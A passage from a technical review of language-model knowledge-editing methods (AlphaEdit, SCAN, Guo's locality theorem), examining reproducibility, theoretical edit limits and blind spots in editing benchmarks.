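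Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated AlphaEdit's main experiment and got nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity. They could not reproduce the consistency score, which measures whether longer texts fit the new fact. It was 3.4 for LLaMA-3 in their run and 32.4 in the original paper, and they could not find the reason.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Edits gradually filling a limited space would produce such a decline, but the decline alone doesn't prove that explanation. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer models. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to assumptions about model structure. Phi-3, for example, combines matrices that the original models keep separate.

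### SCAN and the switch that applies an edit

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids accumulated damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It uses a sparse transcoder, a separate network that takes the same input as a feed-forward block and reproduces its output with a few active features. SCAN estimates how strongly each feature influences the old answer and discards the weak ones. It then takes the remaining features that are active at the subject's last token and trains their output vectors towards the new answer. When the model runs, SCAN adds the difference between the edited and original feature outputs to the residual stream.

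A check decides whether a question concerns an edited fact. SCAN finds the important features for the question and compares them with the set saved for each edit:

similarity = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

If an edit has 10 features and a question has 8, with 6 in common, the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. The edit takes effect only if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

Liu and colleagues report that Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after 3,000 SCAN edits, while models edited with other methods got worse as edits accumulated. SCAN's design explains much of this, because an exam question that doesn't trigger the check goes through the original model, however many edits are stored. The exams therefore mainly test whether the check stays off when it should. They are a weak test of implied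 facts, where the check may need to activate for a question about a different subject. The old association also remains in the weights, as with the removable gates in the erasure experiments, and SCAN has to trace features for each new question, which adds computation.

### A limit on local edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a theorem that no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general when a model stores enough facts. It treats the edited part of the model as a matrix W that stores n features. Each feature i has a key wᵢ and a value vᵢ, with Wwᵢ = vᵢ. The other symbols are

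- d, the number of dimensions of a key
- α = n/d, the number of features per dimension
- c, a constant that sets how much keys overlap
- v′ᵢ, the new value for feature i, and ΔW, the change to the matrix.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than 1, so the model stores more features than it has dimensions, and that the keys are nearly orthogonal. The overlap between any two keys is at most c/√d, and the squared overlaps of one key with all the others add up to at most c²α. Perfect generalisation means that the edited key produces exactly the new value, and perfect locality means that no other key's output changes.

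The core of the argument is simple. With more keys than dimensions, each key is in general a weighted sum of the others. A linear change that does nothing to the others does nothing to their sum either, so it can't change the chosen fact. The toy model reached the same point when it had three facts to protect. Guo then puts a size on the damage. Averaged over all other features j,

average ‖ΔWwⱼ‖ ≥ (c/√d) × ‖v′ᵢ − vᵢ‖ × (1 − 1/α)

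If η is the size of an edit and τ is the total disturbance one is willing to tolerate, the number of edits before the damage exceeds τ is

K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, α = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives a limit of about 13 edits.

The general result is more convincing than this number. In the report's terms, the theorem is about efficacy, because it covers one exact key, not the different keys that paraphrases produce. The overlap assumption sets only a maximum, but proving a minimum amount of damage requires a minimum overlap, which the proof gets by treating keys as random. The formula for K\* also adds up the damage as if every edit pushed in the same direction. If the directions were random, the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits, and the limit would be about 13², or roughly 160.

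The choice of d matters even more. An α of 2.1 implies about 8,600 stored features. The matrix that ROME edits in Llama-2 7B takes its keys from 11,008 neurons, so 8,600 keys could fit without forced overlap. The model must store far more than 8,600 facts, so α is probably above 1 anyway, but then 2.1 is the wrong value. Later layers in real models can also absorb a small disturbance, and a locality test counts an answer as unchanged even if the vector behind it has moved slightly.

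Guo compared the limit with the share of 5,000 trivia facts that Llama-2 7B retained after each number of edits.

| Edits | Retained after ROME | Retained after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

With ROME, retention fell below 90 per cent between 10 and 15 edits, close to the prediction. The match is partly built in, because Guo set τ at the level where trivia answers begin to suffer, and raising τ from 0.05 to 0.15 would move the predicted limit from 6 edits to 19. Predictions for five other models, from GPT-2 Small to Mistral-7B, also came within the margin of error. The prediction was less accurate for MEMIT, which edits three layers and so has a predicted limit of 38 edits. Its retention fell below 90 per cent soon after 15. Guo puts that point at about 25, which the table doesn't support.

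AlphaEdit's thousands of edits show that 13 is not a general limit on useful edits. They don't refute the theorem, because specificity did fall. The theorem assumes keys are spread evenly over all dimensions, but AlphaEdit works because real keys use some directions much less than others.

### What standard benchmarks miss

CounterFact, the most common benchmark for fact edits, checks locality with questions about related subjects that share the edited property, and ROME and MEMIT do well on these. It has no equivalent test for the subject's other properties, to which MEMIT spread the new answer in about three quarters of cases. ZsRE, the other common benchmark, asks one unrelated question per edit. LLaMA-3 answered only 31.9 per cent of these correctly before any editing and 32.6 per cent after AlphaEdit's 2,000 edits, so the same procedure that lowered the score by 21.6 points on CounterFact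 appears harmless on ZsRE.

RippleEdits fills part of the gap, but it tests only facts within two steps of the edited one. Cohen and colleagues note that an edit to the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, and that their benchmark doesn't check this. There are too many distant facts to test, and no automatic way to decide which of them an edit should leave unchanged. Test writers therefore choose facts that are logically linked to the edited one, and can miss damage that spreads through overlaps inside the model. For example, no question about facts would catch a political stance spreading from crime to other topics.

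Average scores hide rare edits that destroy a model. If one edit in 1,000 does this and the researcher resets the weights after each edit, the average falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Measuring perplexity after every edit would reveal the collapse, and it takes little compute.

General tests cover only the abilities their designers chose. AlphaEdit's six language tasks, for example, did not include refusals of unsafe requests. Suresh and Hariharan added XSTest, which examines what a model refuses, and found that large numbers of edits, none of them about safety, weakened the model's refusal behaviour and lowered its performance on two tests of reading and common sense.
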